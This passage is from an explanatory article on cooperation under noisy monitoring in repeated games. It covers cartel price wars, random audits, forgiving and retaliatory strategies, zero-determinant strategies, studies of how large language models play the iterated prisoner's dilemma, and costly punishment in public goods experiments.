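4. They then return to the restricted outputs.

A firm that overproduces earns more now but makes a price war more likely. The agreement holds if, at the agreed outputs, the extra profit from producing slightly more equals the expected loss from the added risk of a price war.

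The running example shows how much this costs the players. Suppose two players see the same signal, which is bad 10% of the time when both cooperate and 90% of the time when one defects. After a bad signal, both defect for k rounds and then cooperate again. If f is the false alarm rate, the arrangement is worth

P / (1 − δ) + (R − P) / (1 − δ + f(δ − δᵏ⁺¹))

to each player. The first term is the value of permanent mutual defection, and the second is what cooperation adds, reduced by the false alarms. At δ = 0.9, one round of punishment is too little to deter defection. Two rounds are enough, and the arrangement is then worth 27.1 points, compared with 30 if there were no errors. Permanent punishment would also deter defection, but it would reduce the value to 20.5.

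In the equilibrium of Green and Porter's model, no firm defects. Each firm can work out that its rivals have kept to the agreement and that a low price therefore reflects weak demand. The firms start a price war anyway. Once the others have raised their output, no firm can gain by restricting its own. And if the firms did not respond to low prices, each could overproduce without risk, so none would have an interest in keeping to the agreement.

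In the model, recurring price wars are part of what keeps the cartel stable. Economists had often taken them as a sign that a cartel was failing, and some argued that regulators had no need to intervene. Green and Porter also point out that firms following the best trigger-price strategy give up some monopoly profit in normal periods so that they can have fewer or shorter price wars.

### Evidence from a railroad cartel

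The best-known test of the model uses the Joint Executive Committee, a legal cartel of railroads that carried grain from Chicago to the Atlantic coast in the 1880s. It set official rates and gave each railroad a share of the traffic. Robert Porter used weekly prices and quantities from 1880 to 1886 to estimate when the railroads were cooperating. His estimates were close to a hypothetical example in Green and Porter's paper. In that example, a price war has a 2.5% chance of starting in any normal week and lasts ten weeks, so the industry has about one a year.

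Lee and Porter (1984) used a method that allows for some weeks being misclassified. They found that the railroads sometimes reverted to noncooperative behaviour and that prices fell significantly when they did.

Even with the full record, it is hard to say exactly when cooperation broke down. *Commodity Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880–1886* (Mariuzzo and Walsh, 2013) compares several classifications of the same 328 weeks. Press reports from the time show 203 weeks of stable cooperation, Porter's estimates show 246, and a count based on an 1893 Senate report gives 251.

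If the railroads were reacting to actual cheating, unusual market shares should have come before the price wars. According to Mariuzzo and Walsh, Ellison (1994) tested four such warning signs and found little evidence that any of them mattered, but found that random changes in demand did. Mariuzzo and Walsh themselves found that unexpected movements in New York grain prices set off the price wars. Both results fit a cartel that punishes in response to bad luck. But they don't show what the railroads believed at the time, and managers who wrongly suspected each other of cheating could have produced the same pattern. Ellison claims only "some support" for the theory.

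In *Price Wars and the Stability of Collusion*, Levenstein (1997) found that imperfect monitoring explained some price wars in the American bromine industry between 1885 and 1914, but that the more severe ones were part of a bargaining process in which firms tried to force a new agreement.

### Tracing a bad outcome to one agent

Green and Porter's firms punish everyone because they can't do anything else. The price doesn't show which firm overproduced, and because they all sell the same product at the same price, they couldn't punish a suspect alone even if they had one.

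Punishing both players lowers their combined score more than punishing only the likely defector. In the running example, a round of mutual defection lowers it by 4 points. If they know that A is the likely defector, A can cooperate for a round while B defects. A then gets 0 instead of 3 and B gets 5 instead of 3, so the combined score falls by only 1 point. A has reason to accept this if refusing would bring something worse.

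Patience doesn't remove the loss from joint punishment. With the shared signal described above, players who can only punish by both defecting can't average more than 2.75 points a round, however much they value the future. A punishment severe enough to deter a defector also falls on cooperators after one round in ten. Radner mentions a more general result for partnerships, in which equilibrium payoffs can stay a fixed distance below the efficient level if players discount the future at all. His own model avoids the problem because only the agent's actions are hidden.

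Groups can identify defectors more easily when defections by different members have different effects. Suppose A and B jointly run an online service. If neglect by A mostly causes data errors and neglect by B mostly causes outages, a run of outages suggests that B is at fault. Users could not tell this from a single measure of whether the service worked.

Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994) stated this requirement exactly in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*. For any two players, no deviation by one may produce the same probabilities of public outcomes as a deviation by the other. If the game has action profiles with that property, sufficiently patient players can sustain any achievable combination of payoffs that gives each player more than they could guarantee themselves, much as they could if they saw each other's actions. They don't need to identify who was responsible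 from any single outcome, because they can rely on differences in how often outcomes occur over time.

*Folk theorems by FLM (1994)* (2005), a set of blog notes on the paper, distinguishes this pairwise condition from a second, individual condition, which requires that the outcomes make it possible to tell each player's own actions apart. A group can meet the individual condition but fail the pairwise one. Its members then know that somebody has probably defected but can't tell who.

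This gives designers a reason to record each agent's contribution as well as the overall result. If the users of a shared power reserve can see only how much is left, they have to direct any response to a sudden drop at the whole group. With a meter on each user's withdrawals, they can respond to the one who took too much.

### When each agent sees something different

The trigger-price model also needs every firm to see the same price, so that they all know when a price war starts and ends. In many situations, though, each agent has its own evidence, a condition game theorists call private monitoring. A seller that loses customers may suspect a rival of secret discounts, but the other sellers don't see those lost sales.

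Suppose two players each misread 10% of the other's cooperative moves, and their errors are independent. When both cooperate, there is an 18% chance that exactly one of them misreads the other's move and a 1% chance that both do. A player who retaliates is therefore usually responding to a misreading its partner doesn't know about, so the retaliation looks to the partner like an unprovoked defection.

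The threat to retaliate may also no longer be credible. Suppose both players intend to use grim trigger at δ = 0.9, each notices 90% of the other's defections, and A sees a bad signal in the first round. If A believes that B is following the strategy, B must have cooperated, so the signal was a mistake. B has probably seen nothing wrong and will cooperate again with probability 90%. A can expect about 17 points if it ignores the signal and returns to the strategy, but only about 14 if it starts to retaliate, so A does better to ignore the signal. B can work this out too, and can then expect no retaliation for defecting in the first round.

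This problem does not arise when the signal is public. A would know that B had seen the same bad signal and was about to defect, so A's best reply would be to defect too.

The simplest remedy is to make the information public. Green and Porter imagine a trade association that sends weekly price data to all its members, which gives them a common basis for deciding when to punish. Agents can also tell each other what they have seen, but they need a reason to report honestly.

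### Random audits

An inspector can check some actions directly instead of relying on noisy signals. In an inspection game, an agent decides whether to break a rule while an inspector decides whether to check.

If breaking the rule gains an agent 2 points and the penalty for getting caught is 10, checking 20% of its actions is enough to meet the deterrence condition. If inspections have the error rates used above, the inspector has to check 25% instead, and honest agents lose an average of a quarter of a point per action to mistaken penalties.

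The checks must be unpredictable. If an inspector checks every fifth delivery, a supplier who notices the pattern can cheat on the other four.

Random checks are also useful in large groups, because each check examines a particular agent. Theorists have found that when group members' actions are observed with noise, auditing each member with the same probability supports cooperation nearly as well as any other use of the same amount of information. Schemes that punish the whole group together work only under much stricter conditions.

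Some violations persist if the inspector is also self-interested. Suppose the inspector loses 1 point for each inspection and gains 20 for each violation it catches. If nobody broke the rule, the inspector would do better by not checking, and agents would then start to break it. If everyone broke it, the inspector would always check, and agents would stop. In equilibrium, both sides choose at random. The inspector checks 20% of actions, which leaves the agent indifferent between complying and not. The agent breaks the rule 5% of the time, which leaves the inspector indifferent between checking and not.

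A larger penalty doesn't reduce violations in this equilibrium. If the penalty doubles to 20, the inspector needs to check only half as often. The violation rate stays at 5% because it depends only on the inspector's costs and rewards. Halving the cost of an inspection, or doubling the reward for catching a violation, would cut the violation rate to 2.5%.

An inspector that can commit in advance does better to announce an inspection rate slightly above 20% and stick to it, which can remove the incentive to break the rule. Its inspections will find nothing, so it has to resist the temptation, or pressure from whoever pays for them, to cut back.

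Inspectors can also use noisy signals to decide where to look. With the monitor from the beginning of this section, checking a random action has a 5% chance of finding a defection, which at these values only just covers the cost of the check. Checking a flagged action has a 32% chance and is worth 6.4 points on average. An inspector who checked only the 14% of actions that raise a flag would find 90% of the defections. If the inspections are accurate, the only consequence of a false alarm for an honest agent is being checked.

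## How hard to retaliate, and when to forgive

Once an agent concludes that its partner has probably defected, it needs a response severe enough to deter further defection but no more damaging than necessary. Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move, so it answers each defection with exactly one of its own. This works well only as long as neither agent makes a mistake.

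### One mistake between two tit-for-tat players

Suppose A and B both play tit-for-tat, and in round 3 A means to cooperate but defects by accident.

| Round | A | B | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | cooperates | cooperates | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | defects by accident | cooperates | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | cooperates | defects | 0 | 5 |
| 5 | defects | cooperates | 5 | 0 |
| 6 | cooperates | defects | 0 | 5 |

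In round 4, B copies A's accidental defection while A copies B's earlier cooperation. In round 5 they swap roles, and they keep swapping. Each now averages 2.5 points per round instead of 3, and only another mistake can change the pattern. Both return to cooperation if the player due to defect cooperates by accident, but both defect from then on if the player due to cooperate defects by accident.

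Over a very long game, the two spend a quarter of their rounds in mutual cooperation, half in alternating retaliation and a quarter in mutual defection. That averages 2.25 points, which is what they would get by tossing coins. Making mistakes rarer doesn't raise this average, because a mistake is also the only way out of a feud. (It does help in short games, which may end before anything goes wrong.)

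Retaliating may not be in the agent's own interest. At δ = 0.9, an agent that answers a tit-for-tat partner's single slip gets 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, worth about 26.3 points. If it lets the slip pass, the partner copies its cooperation and the agent gets 30. Forgiving is better whenever δ is above 2/3. But tit-for-tat deters defection only when δ is at least 2/3, since a partner that defects once and then accepts the retaliation gains 2 points now and loses 3 in the next round. So whenever δ is high enough for the threat to deter defection, a self-interested agent would rather not carry it out, except at exactly 2/3, where it is indifferent.

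### Four repairs and their prices

Tit-for-two-tats retaliates only after two defections in a row, so an isolated accident goes unpunished. But a partner that knows the rule can defect every second round without facing retaliation. The partner then averages 4 points per round and the tit-for-two-tats player 1.5.

Generous tit-for-tat always cooperates after cooperation, and after a defection it still cooperates with some probability g. Because the forgiveness is random, a partner can't time its defections around it. Nowak and Sigmund (1992), in *Tit for tat in heterogeneous populations*, give the best forgiveness rate for long games with rare mistakes as

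min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)}.

Each term is a forgiveness rate g above which a partner gains by defecting. A partner that defects once gains T − R. If it cooperates in the next round, the agent retaliates with probability 1 − g, and the partner then gets S instead of R. The partner breaks even when g equals 1 − (T − R)/(R − S), which is 1/3 with the running payoffs. A partner that always defects gets T when the agent forgives and P otherwise, which averages R when g equals (R − P)/(T − P), or 1/2. The lower limit applies, so the best rate is 1/3. This limit falls when future payoffs count for less, to about 0.26 at δ = 0.9.

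Much smaller amounts of forgiveness restore most of the cooperation lost to mistakes. If 1% of moves go wrong, two tit-for-tat players cooperate in half of all rounds in the long run. If they forgive one defection in ten, they cooperate in 92% of rounds, and if they forgive one in three, in 97%. In Nowak and Sigmund's evolutionary simulations, strict tit-for-tat players reduced the number of defectors and were then replaced by more generous players.

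Under contrite tit-for-tat, a player's response depends on who defected first. A player that defects without justification loses its good standing and regains it by cooperating. A player in good standing can defect against a partner in bad standing without losing its own. After A's accidental defection in round 3, B defects in round 4, while A cooperates because it is in bad standing. Both cooperate again in round 5. Over rounds 3 and 4, each player scores 1 point less than it would have if both had cooperated.

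Contrition repairs errors in carrying out an action but not errors in observing one, because it works only if both players agree on what happened. If A cooperates and B misreads the move as a defection, B retaliates and believes it is justified. A sees an unprovoked defection and retaliates in turn, and the two end up alternating defections just as ordinary tit-for-tat players would.

Under win-stay lose-shift, a player ignores its partner's intentions. It repeats its last move if that move earned T or R and switches if it earned P or S. If A accidentally defects, A earns 5 and defects again, while B earns 0 and switches to defection. Both then earn 1, so they return to cooperation after a single round of mutual defection, without either needing to know who caused the conflict.

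This response deters a deliberate defector only if 2R is greater than T + P, because a partner that defects once gets T and then P, whereas two rounds of cooperation would bring 2R. The payoffs in the running example just fail this test, since both sides equal 6. For any δ below 1, the partner does slightly better by defecting because the larger payoff comes first. At δ = 0.9, it gets 5.9 instead of 5.7. Raising R from 3 to 3.2 would be enough to reverse this.

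The table compares the strategies at δ = 0.9, where generous tit-for-tat forgives one defection in three. The last two columns give expected totals when the partner always defects.

| Strategy | After one accidental defection | Strategy's total | Defector's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | Retaliation alternates until another mistake | 9 | 14 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | Cooperation resumes at once | 8.1 | 17.6 |
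| Generous tit-for-tat | Two more defections on average | 6 | 26 |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | One more defection | 9 | 14 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | One round of mutual defection | 4.7 | 31.1 |

A steady cooperator would get 30, and win-stay lose-shift is the only one of the five strategies that lets a constant defector get more than that here. Tit-for-two-tats does worse against the alternating defector, which gets 40.5. Contrite tit-for-tat looks best in the table, but it needs a shared record of events, which many agents don't have.

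Simple learners may arrive at win-stay lose-shift despite its weakness. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) describes earlier work in which learning algorithms that kept the same partner rarely used grim trigger and sustained cooperation largely through win-stay lose-shift.

### The shortest punishment that deters

An agent can also punish for a fixed number of rounds and then return to cooperation. Suppose that both players defect for k rounds after a defection. The defector gained T − R and now loses R − P in each punishment round, so the threat deters if

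T − R ≤ (R − P)(δ + δ² + … + δᵏ).

With the running payoffs, T − R and R − P are both 2, so the sum in the last bracket has to reach 1. At δ = 0.9, one round gives 0.9, which falls short, and two rounds give 1.71. Two rounds are enough for any δ above about 0.62, and three for any above about 0.54. As δ falls toward 1/2, the number of rounds needed grows without limit.

At δ = 0.9, two rounds of retaliation are enough, and each player would lose 3.4 points, compared with 11.7 over ten rounds and 18 under permanent defection.

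The one-sided penalty, in which an identified defector cooperates while the victim defects, is more severe and less wasteful. The defector loses R − S, or 3 points, so one round is enough at δ = 0.9. Accepting the penalty and returning to cooperation is worth 27 points to the defector, while refusing for one round and then accepting the same penalty is worth only 25.3. Contrite tit-for-tat uses this penalty.

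Suppose that A and B have drifted into mutual defection and neither has a plan for ending it. A can't tell whether B always defects or is playing tit-for-tat and copying A's defections. If A cooperates once and B always defects, A loses 1 point. If B plays tit-for-tat, the same move restores cooperation, and A gains 17 points at δ = 0.9. Cooperating once is therefore worthwhile if the chance that B would reciprocate is more than about 5.6% at δ = 0.9, or about 21% at δ = 0.7.

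### Responding in proportion

Most real defections are partial. A supplier ships 90 units out of 100, or a service runs more slowly than agreed, and the partner can answer with a partial response. Suppose that each unit delivered costs the sender c and is worth b to the receiver, and that an agent answers a shortfall of d by withholding m times d in the next round. Falling short by d saves the sender c × d and costs it δ × b × m × d a round later, so the response deters if

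m ≥ c / (δb).

If a unit is worth three times its cost and δ is 0.9, m has to be at least 0.37. m also has an upper limit, because the partner may be using the same rule. If so, an original shortfall of d leads to further shortfalls of md, m²d, m³d and so on. When m is below 1, these shrink toward zero, and the total, including the original, is d / (1 − m). With m = 0.5, a shortfall of 10 units leads to 20 in all. When m equals 1, the shortfalls continue at the same size indefinitely, as between two tit-for-tat players, and when m is above 1, they grow.

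So an agent that retaliates with less harm than it received can still deter, and a dispute that starts by accident will fade. The margin below 1 matters because agents seldom measure harm without bias. In *Two Eyes for an Eye*, Sukhwinder Shergill and colleagues (2003) had two people take turns pressing on each other's finger through a device that measured the force. They told each person to press exactly as hard as the other just had, and neither knew the other's instructions. The force rose by about 38% per turn on average. At that rate it would be 13 times as strong after eight turns, though both people believed they were responding in kind.

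The researchers attribute the escalation to the brain discounting sensations that its own movements produce, so a push feels weaker to the person giving it than to the person receiving it. In a follow-up test, people matched the force much more accurately when they pressed through a joystick that controlled a motor instead of pressing directly. If two agents overestimated harm by 38% in every exchange, they would have to keep m below 0.72 for a quarrel to fade. These experiments measured pressure on a finger, and the bias in a commercial dispute could be larger or smaller.

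A systematic measurement error does the same damage between software agents. Suppose a carrier loses 5 units from every shipment, and the buyer and seller each match exactly what they receive. The seller ships 100 units, the buyer counts 95 and pays for 95, and the seller ships 95 next time. Trade shrinks by 5 units with every exchange until nothing is left. If each side instead subtracts only half the shortfall it sees from the full 100 units, the seller's shipments settle at about 98 units and the buyer's payments at about 97. The buyer could also ignore shortfalls of up to 5 units, which would end the dispute but would let a dishonest seller with a reliable carrier keep 5 units each time.

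### Programs and people in noisy games

In *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1995), Jianzhong Wu and Robert Axelrod added three of the repairs to a varied population, the 63 programs from Axelrod's second tournament, and gave every move a 1% chance of going wrong. The repairs were a generous tit-for-tat that forgave one defection in ten, a contrite tit-for-tat, and win-stay lose-shift. Generosity was highly effective against programs that had not adapted to noise. When the other players had adapted, contrition did even better, because it restored cooperation quickly without giving exploiters anything. Win-stay lose-shift was not robust, as its results against constant defectors would suggest.

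The errors in that tournament affected only how moves were carried out, and both players saw what had really happened. Contrition depends on those conditions. Where players often misread each other's moves, generosity is probably the safer choice.

People in laboratory experiments also tend to be patient. For *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Drew Fudenberg, David Rand and Anna Dreber (2012) had 384 participants play repeated prisoner's dilemmas in which a computer sometimes reversed a player's chosen move, one time in eight in most treatments. Players could see their partner's actual move but not the intended one. After each round the game continued with probability 7/8, so it lasted eight rounds on average. Cooperating cost a player 2 units and gave the partner between 1.5 and 4 times as much.

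With that much noise, two players who always mean to cooperate have only a 12% chance of getting through eight rounds without an accidental defection. Roughly half of the participants cooperated in the first round at the lowest benefit, where no equilibrium supports cooperation, and about three quarters did at the higher benefits. Many of the successful strategies in those treatments were lenient, waiting for a second or third defection before retaliating, and many also returned to cooperation after punishing. Cooperative strategies earned more than uncooperative ones whenever cooperation was an equilibrium.

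Lenience worked in this experiment partly because few participants tried to exploit it. In Axelrod's second tournament, other strategies did exploit tit-for-two-tats. How lenient an agent can safely be depends on how many of its partners would take advantage, which it can estimate from its own records but not from the game's payoffs.

### Strategies that fix how the payoffs compare

Besides making defection unprofitable, a player in a long repeated game can fix the relationship between its own average payoff and its partner's, whatever the partner does. William Press and Freeman Dyson (2012) showed this and called such strategies zero-determinant, after a step in their proof.

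A player that looks only at the last round cooperates with a probability that depends on that round's outcome. The expected change in its cooperation is this probability minus 1 if it has just cooperated, or the probability itself if it has just defected. Over a long game these changes must average out to zero, because the rate of cooperation can't rise or fall forever. If the player chooses its probabilities so that the expected change is always proportional to some weighted sum of the two players' payoffs, then that sum must average out to zero too.

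Suppose that the player wants its surplus over P, the mutual defection payoff of 1, to be three times its partner's. It can set each change to

[(own payoff − 1) − 3 × (partner's payoff − 1)] / 26.

With the running payoffs this gives the following rule:

| Outcome of the last round | Chance that the player cooperates next |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13, or 85% |
| Player cooperated, partner defected | 1/2, or 50% |
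| Player defected, partner cooperated | 7/26, or 27% |
| Both defected | 0 |

Against a partner that always cooperates, the player averages 3.73 points and the partner 1.91. The partner can't do better, since anything that lowers the player's surplus also lowers the partner's own. Press and Dyson called such strategies extortionate.

Extortion has two weaknesses. Two extortioners who meet get 1 point each, because each surplus can be three times the other only if both are zero. A partner can also refuse to give in, and the extortioner then loses three points for every point the partner gives up. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) found that people often withheld full cooperation from extortionate programs, which earned less over the whole game than generous ones.

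The generous programs use the same mathematics but measure from R, the mutual cooperation payoff. One such strategy ensures that its own average falls short of 3 by twice as much as its partner's. It always cooperates after the partner cooperates. When the partner has defected, it forgives one time in eight if it cooperated in that round and one time in four if it defected too. A constant defector then averages 1.89 points and the generous player 0.78. The defector scores more than the generous player but well below the 3 points it would get by cooperating, so a partner that cares only about its own payoff still has good reason to cooperate.

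Tit-for-tat belongs to the same family, since over an infinite game it gives both players equal payoffs. McAvoy, Madhushani Sehwag and colleagues (2025), in *Unilateral incentive alignment in two-agent stochastic games*, explain its success in these terms. A partner that wants to raise its own score can do so only by raising the tit-for-tat player's score too, which turns a conflict of interests into a common problem. They illustrate this with a selfish learner facing different fixed strategies, in a game with payoffs of 5, 3, 0 and −2. Against most strategies the learner ends up always defecting. Against tit-for-tat it quickly learns to cooperate. Against win-stay lose-shift it also learns to cooperate, but slowly, and the other player's payoff may fall in the meantime. (Here 2R is 6 and T + P is 5, so win-stay lose-shift meets its condition.)

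The main contribution of McAvoy and colleagues is to extend the idea to stochastic games, in which the situation changes from round to round. In one of their examples, a red and a blue player compete for coins that alternate between the two colours. A player benefits from picking up any coin, but taking one of the other player's colour harms that player, so cooperating means leaving those coins alone. They propose an algorithm that lets an agent learn from experience, without coordinating with its partner, how to enforce at least approximately a chosen relationship between the payoffs.

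Equal payoffs can still be low. Two players who always defect get 1 point each, and two tit-for-tat players in a noisy game get 2.25 each. Enforcing equality leads to cooperation only if the partner tries to increase its own payoff and learns well enough to find out how.

### How language models retaliate and forgive

Early tests suggested that language models keep retaliating after a single defection. *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4, text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003, Claude 2 and Llama 2 70B in ten-round prisoner's dilemmas with payoffs of 10, 8, 5 and 0. One scripted partner defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 cooperated in the first round, then defected in every later one. It remained unforgiving when the researchers changed the labels, the order of the options and the cover story.

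The payoffs, rather than a grudge, may partly explain this behaviour. The scripted partner never retaliated, so GPT-4 scored 90 points by defecting and would have scored 72 by forgiving at once. When the researchers told it in advance that the partner would defect once and otherwise cooperate, it defected from the start. But it began to cooperate again when they told it that the other player could make mistakes. This didn't change the payoffs, so GPT-4 can't have been following them alone. GPT-4 dates from March 2023, and OpenAI has since released two further generations of models.

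*Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024) tested Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 70B and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Each model played 100-round games against partners that cooperated at random with a fixed probability. Llama 2 switched from almost constant defection to almost constant cooperation when that probability rose above about two thirds. Llama 3 cooperated less than 30% of the time unless the partner always cooperated. No model was ever nice, forgiving and retaliatory at the same time, the combination that made tit-for-tat successful.

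A random partner is an odd test of reciprocity, though, because it doesn't respond to anything. Forgiving it gains nothing and defecting in every round earns the most, so Llama 3's behaviour, which looks the least cooperative, was close to the best reply. The study also found that when Llama 2 could see the whole history of a game against a constant defector, it stopped cooperating after five to ten rounds but later started again, and after round 50 it was cooperating fully. Showing it only the last ten rounds fixed this.

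A better way to identify a strategy is to ask for a move after every possible outcome. Pal, Mallela and colleagues did this in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models* (2026), asking Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B 50 times per situation, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. All five always cooperated after mutual cooperation. When the partner had just exploited them, four always defected, and Llama cooperated 26% of the time. They differed most in what they did after exploiting the partner. Claude always returned to cooperation, Llama did so in 98% of trials, GPT-5 in 54%, Gemini in 2% and GPT-4o never.

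These responses imply that if two copies of GPT-4o played each other and one defected by mistake, both would defect for the rest of the game, because GPT-4o cooperated only after mutual cooperation. After the same mistake, two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 would take turns retaliating, as tit-for-tat players do, but they could not get stuck in mutual defection, because Claude always cooperated after it. Two copies of Llama would have roughly a one in four chance of returning to mutual cooperation in each round, which is close to the best forgiveness rate for these payoffs.

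Pal and colleagues also calculated whether each strategy forms an equilibrium with itself. In an endless game all five do, but with a 1% chance of stopping after each round, only GPT-4o's and Llama's do. Claude's strategy fails for the same reason as win-stay lose-shift. A constant defector alternates between 5 and 1 against it, which is slightly better than a steady 3 if later rounds count for even a little less than earlier ones. Claude's strategy still won 12 of 15 tournaments among the five models' strategies. None of those strategies was aimed at exploiting the others, so the weakness hardly mattered.

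Instructions can easily override all of this. All five models switched to constant defection when told to exploit the other agent as much as possible, though two were slightly less consistent in the opening move. Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o almost always defected when told merely to maximise their own points. All five became forgiving when asked to think about fair outcomes. The chance that the game would end had less influence. Claude kept to the same strategy even when each round had a 50% chance of being the last, although retaliation can barely deter defection in such a short game.

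GPT-5, the newest model in that comparison, came out in August 2025. Affonso covers some later ones, up to GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, all from early 2026. He measured how often each model cooperated after its partner had cooperated and after its partner had defected:

| Model | After cooperation | After defection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.7% | 4.1% |
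| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.8% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 10.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |

Affonso argues that the Claude models' forgiveness keeps them from getting locked into mutual defection after a single transgression. A rate of 4.5% seems too low for that, since a player that forgives this rarely has only a 37% chance of forgiving at least once in ten opportunities. But the figures pool all kinds of partners, including constant defectors, which an agent has no reason to forgive. For the frontier models, they also come from only one trial per combination of game and partner, so the difference between 0.4% and 4.5% may not mean much.

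The result for Llama 3.3 70B is harder to explain. In Affonso's games, it cooperated less after its partner cooperated than after its partner defected, but in Pal and colleagues' tests it almost always cooperated after cooperation. The two studies used different prompts, and Affonso pooled several cooperation games and told the models how many rounds there would be. Still, the way a model retaliates is evidently not fixed, so one can't measure it once and rely on the result.

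A model classified as playing tit-for-tat may not forgive as tit-for-tat does. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) checked how closely models' moves matched the strategies that a classifier assigned to them. Play labelled as unconditional cooperation or defection was often an exact match, but for nearly all play labelled as tit-for-tat or win-stay lose-shift, the label was only the best fit to noisy moves. In most models, play moved further from the textbook strategies as the stakes rose.

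*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Chaipat Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) examines how a model decides to retaliate. The researchers used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a small reasoning model from early 2025 whose internal workings are open to inspection. It played 50 games of 30 rounds, with the running payoffs, against each of five scripted partners. The prompt gave the chance of another round as 70%. After every sentence of the model's reasoning, the researchers measured which kind of partner it represented as most likely and which move it was inclined to make.

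Reasoning made the best move more likely against four of the five partners, but less likely against tit-for-tat. There, the probability the model gave to cooperation, the best move, fell from 71% before reasoning to 35% after. In 94.6% of the rounds where the model's final identification of its tit-for-tat partner was wrong, it had identified the partner correctly earlier in the same reasoning.

The error reinforced itself because tit-for-tat answered the model's defections with defections. As these accumulated in the record, the model increasingly mistook its partner for a constant defector. The model's probability of defecting rose from 55% in the first ten rounds to 73% in the last ten. In one game that the researchers examined closely, the model's reasoning focused early on the risk of punishment and exploitation. The model then dropped its correct guess that the partner was playing tit-for-tat,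 and defected.

With a 70% chance of another round, a peace offer is worth making if the probability that the partner is playing tit-for-tat is above about 21%. The model's estimate of that probability averaged 43% over the last ten rounds, but this average combines games in which it had recognised that its partner was playing tit-for-tat with games in which it had almost ruled this out. In the latter games, the model needed to check whether its partner's defections were responses to its own.

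## Punishment in groups and graduated sanctions

An agent with a single partner can answer a defection by defecting without hurting anyone else. In a public goods game, withholding contributions hurts the other contributors as much as it hurts the free-rider. Those contributors also can't tell this retaliation from free-riding, and if they respond by withholding too, soon nobody contributes. This is probably one reason contributions decline in most repeated public goods experiments.

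Many of these experiments give four players 20 units each, and every unit a player contributes returns 0.4 units to each of the four. If they all contribute everything, each ends with 32. A lone free-rider ends with 44, and the three contributors end with 24 each (*Towards a Biopsychological Understanding of Costly Punishment*).

Peer punishment lets players target a defector. After seeing what everyone contributed, a player can pay to reduce a particular member's earnings. In most experiments, each unit the player spends takes 3 units from the target. Free-riding earns 12 units more than contributing, so the other members can cancel that gain by spending 4 units in total.

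### Who pays for punishment

A member who contributes but never punishes saves its share of those 4 units, and still benefits if the free-rider starts contributing. Game theorists call this second-order free-riding. In a single round, a selfish player gains nothing by punishing, so nobody should punish and free-riders should ignore the threat. If the players know how many rounds there will be, the backward reasoning that rules out cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma also applies, and the option to punish should make no difference in any round.

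In a group that stays together indefinitely, a member who punishes a free-rider can gain more than they spend. If the free-rider starts to contribute 20 units, every other member receives 8 units a round, twice what one of them would spend to punish alone. But each member gains even more if somebody else punishes, so they may all wait.

One remedy is to punish those who fail to punish. In *Investigating the impact of direct punishment on the emergence of cooperation*, Dasgupta and Musolesi (2025) point out that this can go on forever, because that punishment also lowers the punisher's payoff. A group can avoid the regress by collecting money for enforcement in advance, which also reveals who refuses to pay before anyone has defected. But the group then pays for enforcement even when nobody defects. In *State or Nature?*, Kamei, Putterman and Tyran (2014) had groups design and vote on their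 own formal sanctions, and found that these were popular and efficient as long as they carried no up-front cost.

### What people do when they can punish

Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter tested the selfish prediction in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (2000). Participants played the four-player game for ten rounds with punishment and ten without. In groups that stayed together, average contributions were about 85% of the endowment with punishment and 38% without. In groups that changed every round, they were about 58% and 19%.

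Members of a lasting group might punish because they expect to benefit later. In *Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (2002), Fehr and Gächter removed this incentive by grouping their 240 participants so that no two met more than once. Punishing someone could only benefit the strangers that person met in later groups. Still, 84% of participants punished at least once in six rounds, and about three quarters of all punishments went from above-average contributors to below-average ones. In the final round with punishment, 39% of participants contributed everything they had, while 59% contributed nothing in the final round without it. Participants also reported strong anger at free-riders, which may explain why they paid to punish them.

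People sometimes punish cooperators as well as free-riders. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter (2008) ran a ten-round version of the game with fixed groups in 16 cities, with 1,120 participants. They counted a punishment as antisocial if the target had contributed at least as much as the punisher. Antisocial punishment was rare in cities such as Boston and Copenhagen, but in Athens and Muscat people punished generous contributors about as heavily as free-riders. Average contributions with punishment ranged from 5.7 units out of 20 in Athens to 18 in Boston. Antisocial punishment was more common where the rule of law was weak and where people were more tolerant of cheating on taxes or fares. Some of it may have been revenge by free-riders who had been punished earlier.

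In *Winners Don't Punish* (2008), Anna Dreber, David Rand and colleagues had 104 participants play repeated games in pairs, with a 75% chance of another round after each one. Cooperating cost a player 1 unit and gave the partner 2 in one version and 3 in another. Defecting gained the player 1 unit and cost the partner 1. In some sessions, players could also punish, paying 1 unit to make the partner lose 4. The option to punish raised cooperation from 21% to 52% of moves in the first version and from 43% to 60% in the second, but it did not raise average payoffs. The people who earned the most hardly ever punished and usually responded to a partner's defection by defecting too.

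Simon Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton (2008) suspected that such games ended too soon for punishment to raise earnings. In *The Long-Run Benefits of Punishment*, groups of three played for either 10 or 50 rounds, with or without punishment. Over 10 rounds, the cost of punishing cancelled out the benefit of higher contributions. Over 50 rounds, groups with punishment earned significantly more than groups without it, because contributions stayed high and members rarely had to punish anyone.

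### How far these findings conflict

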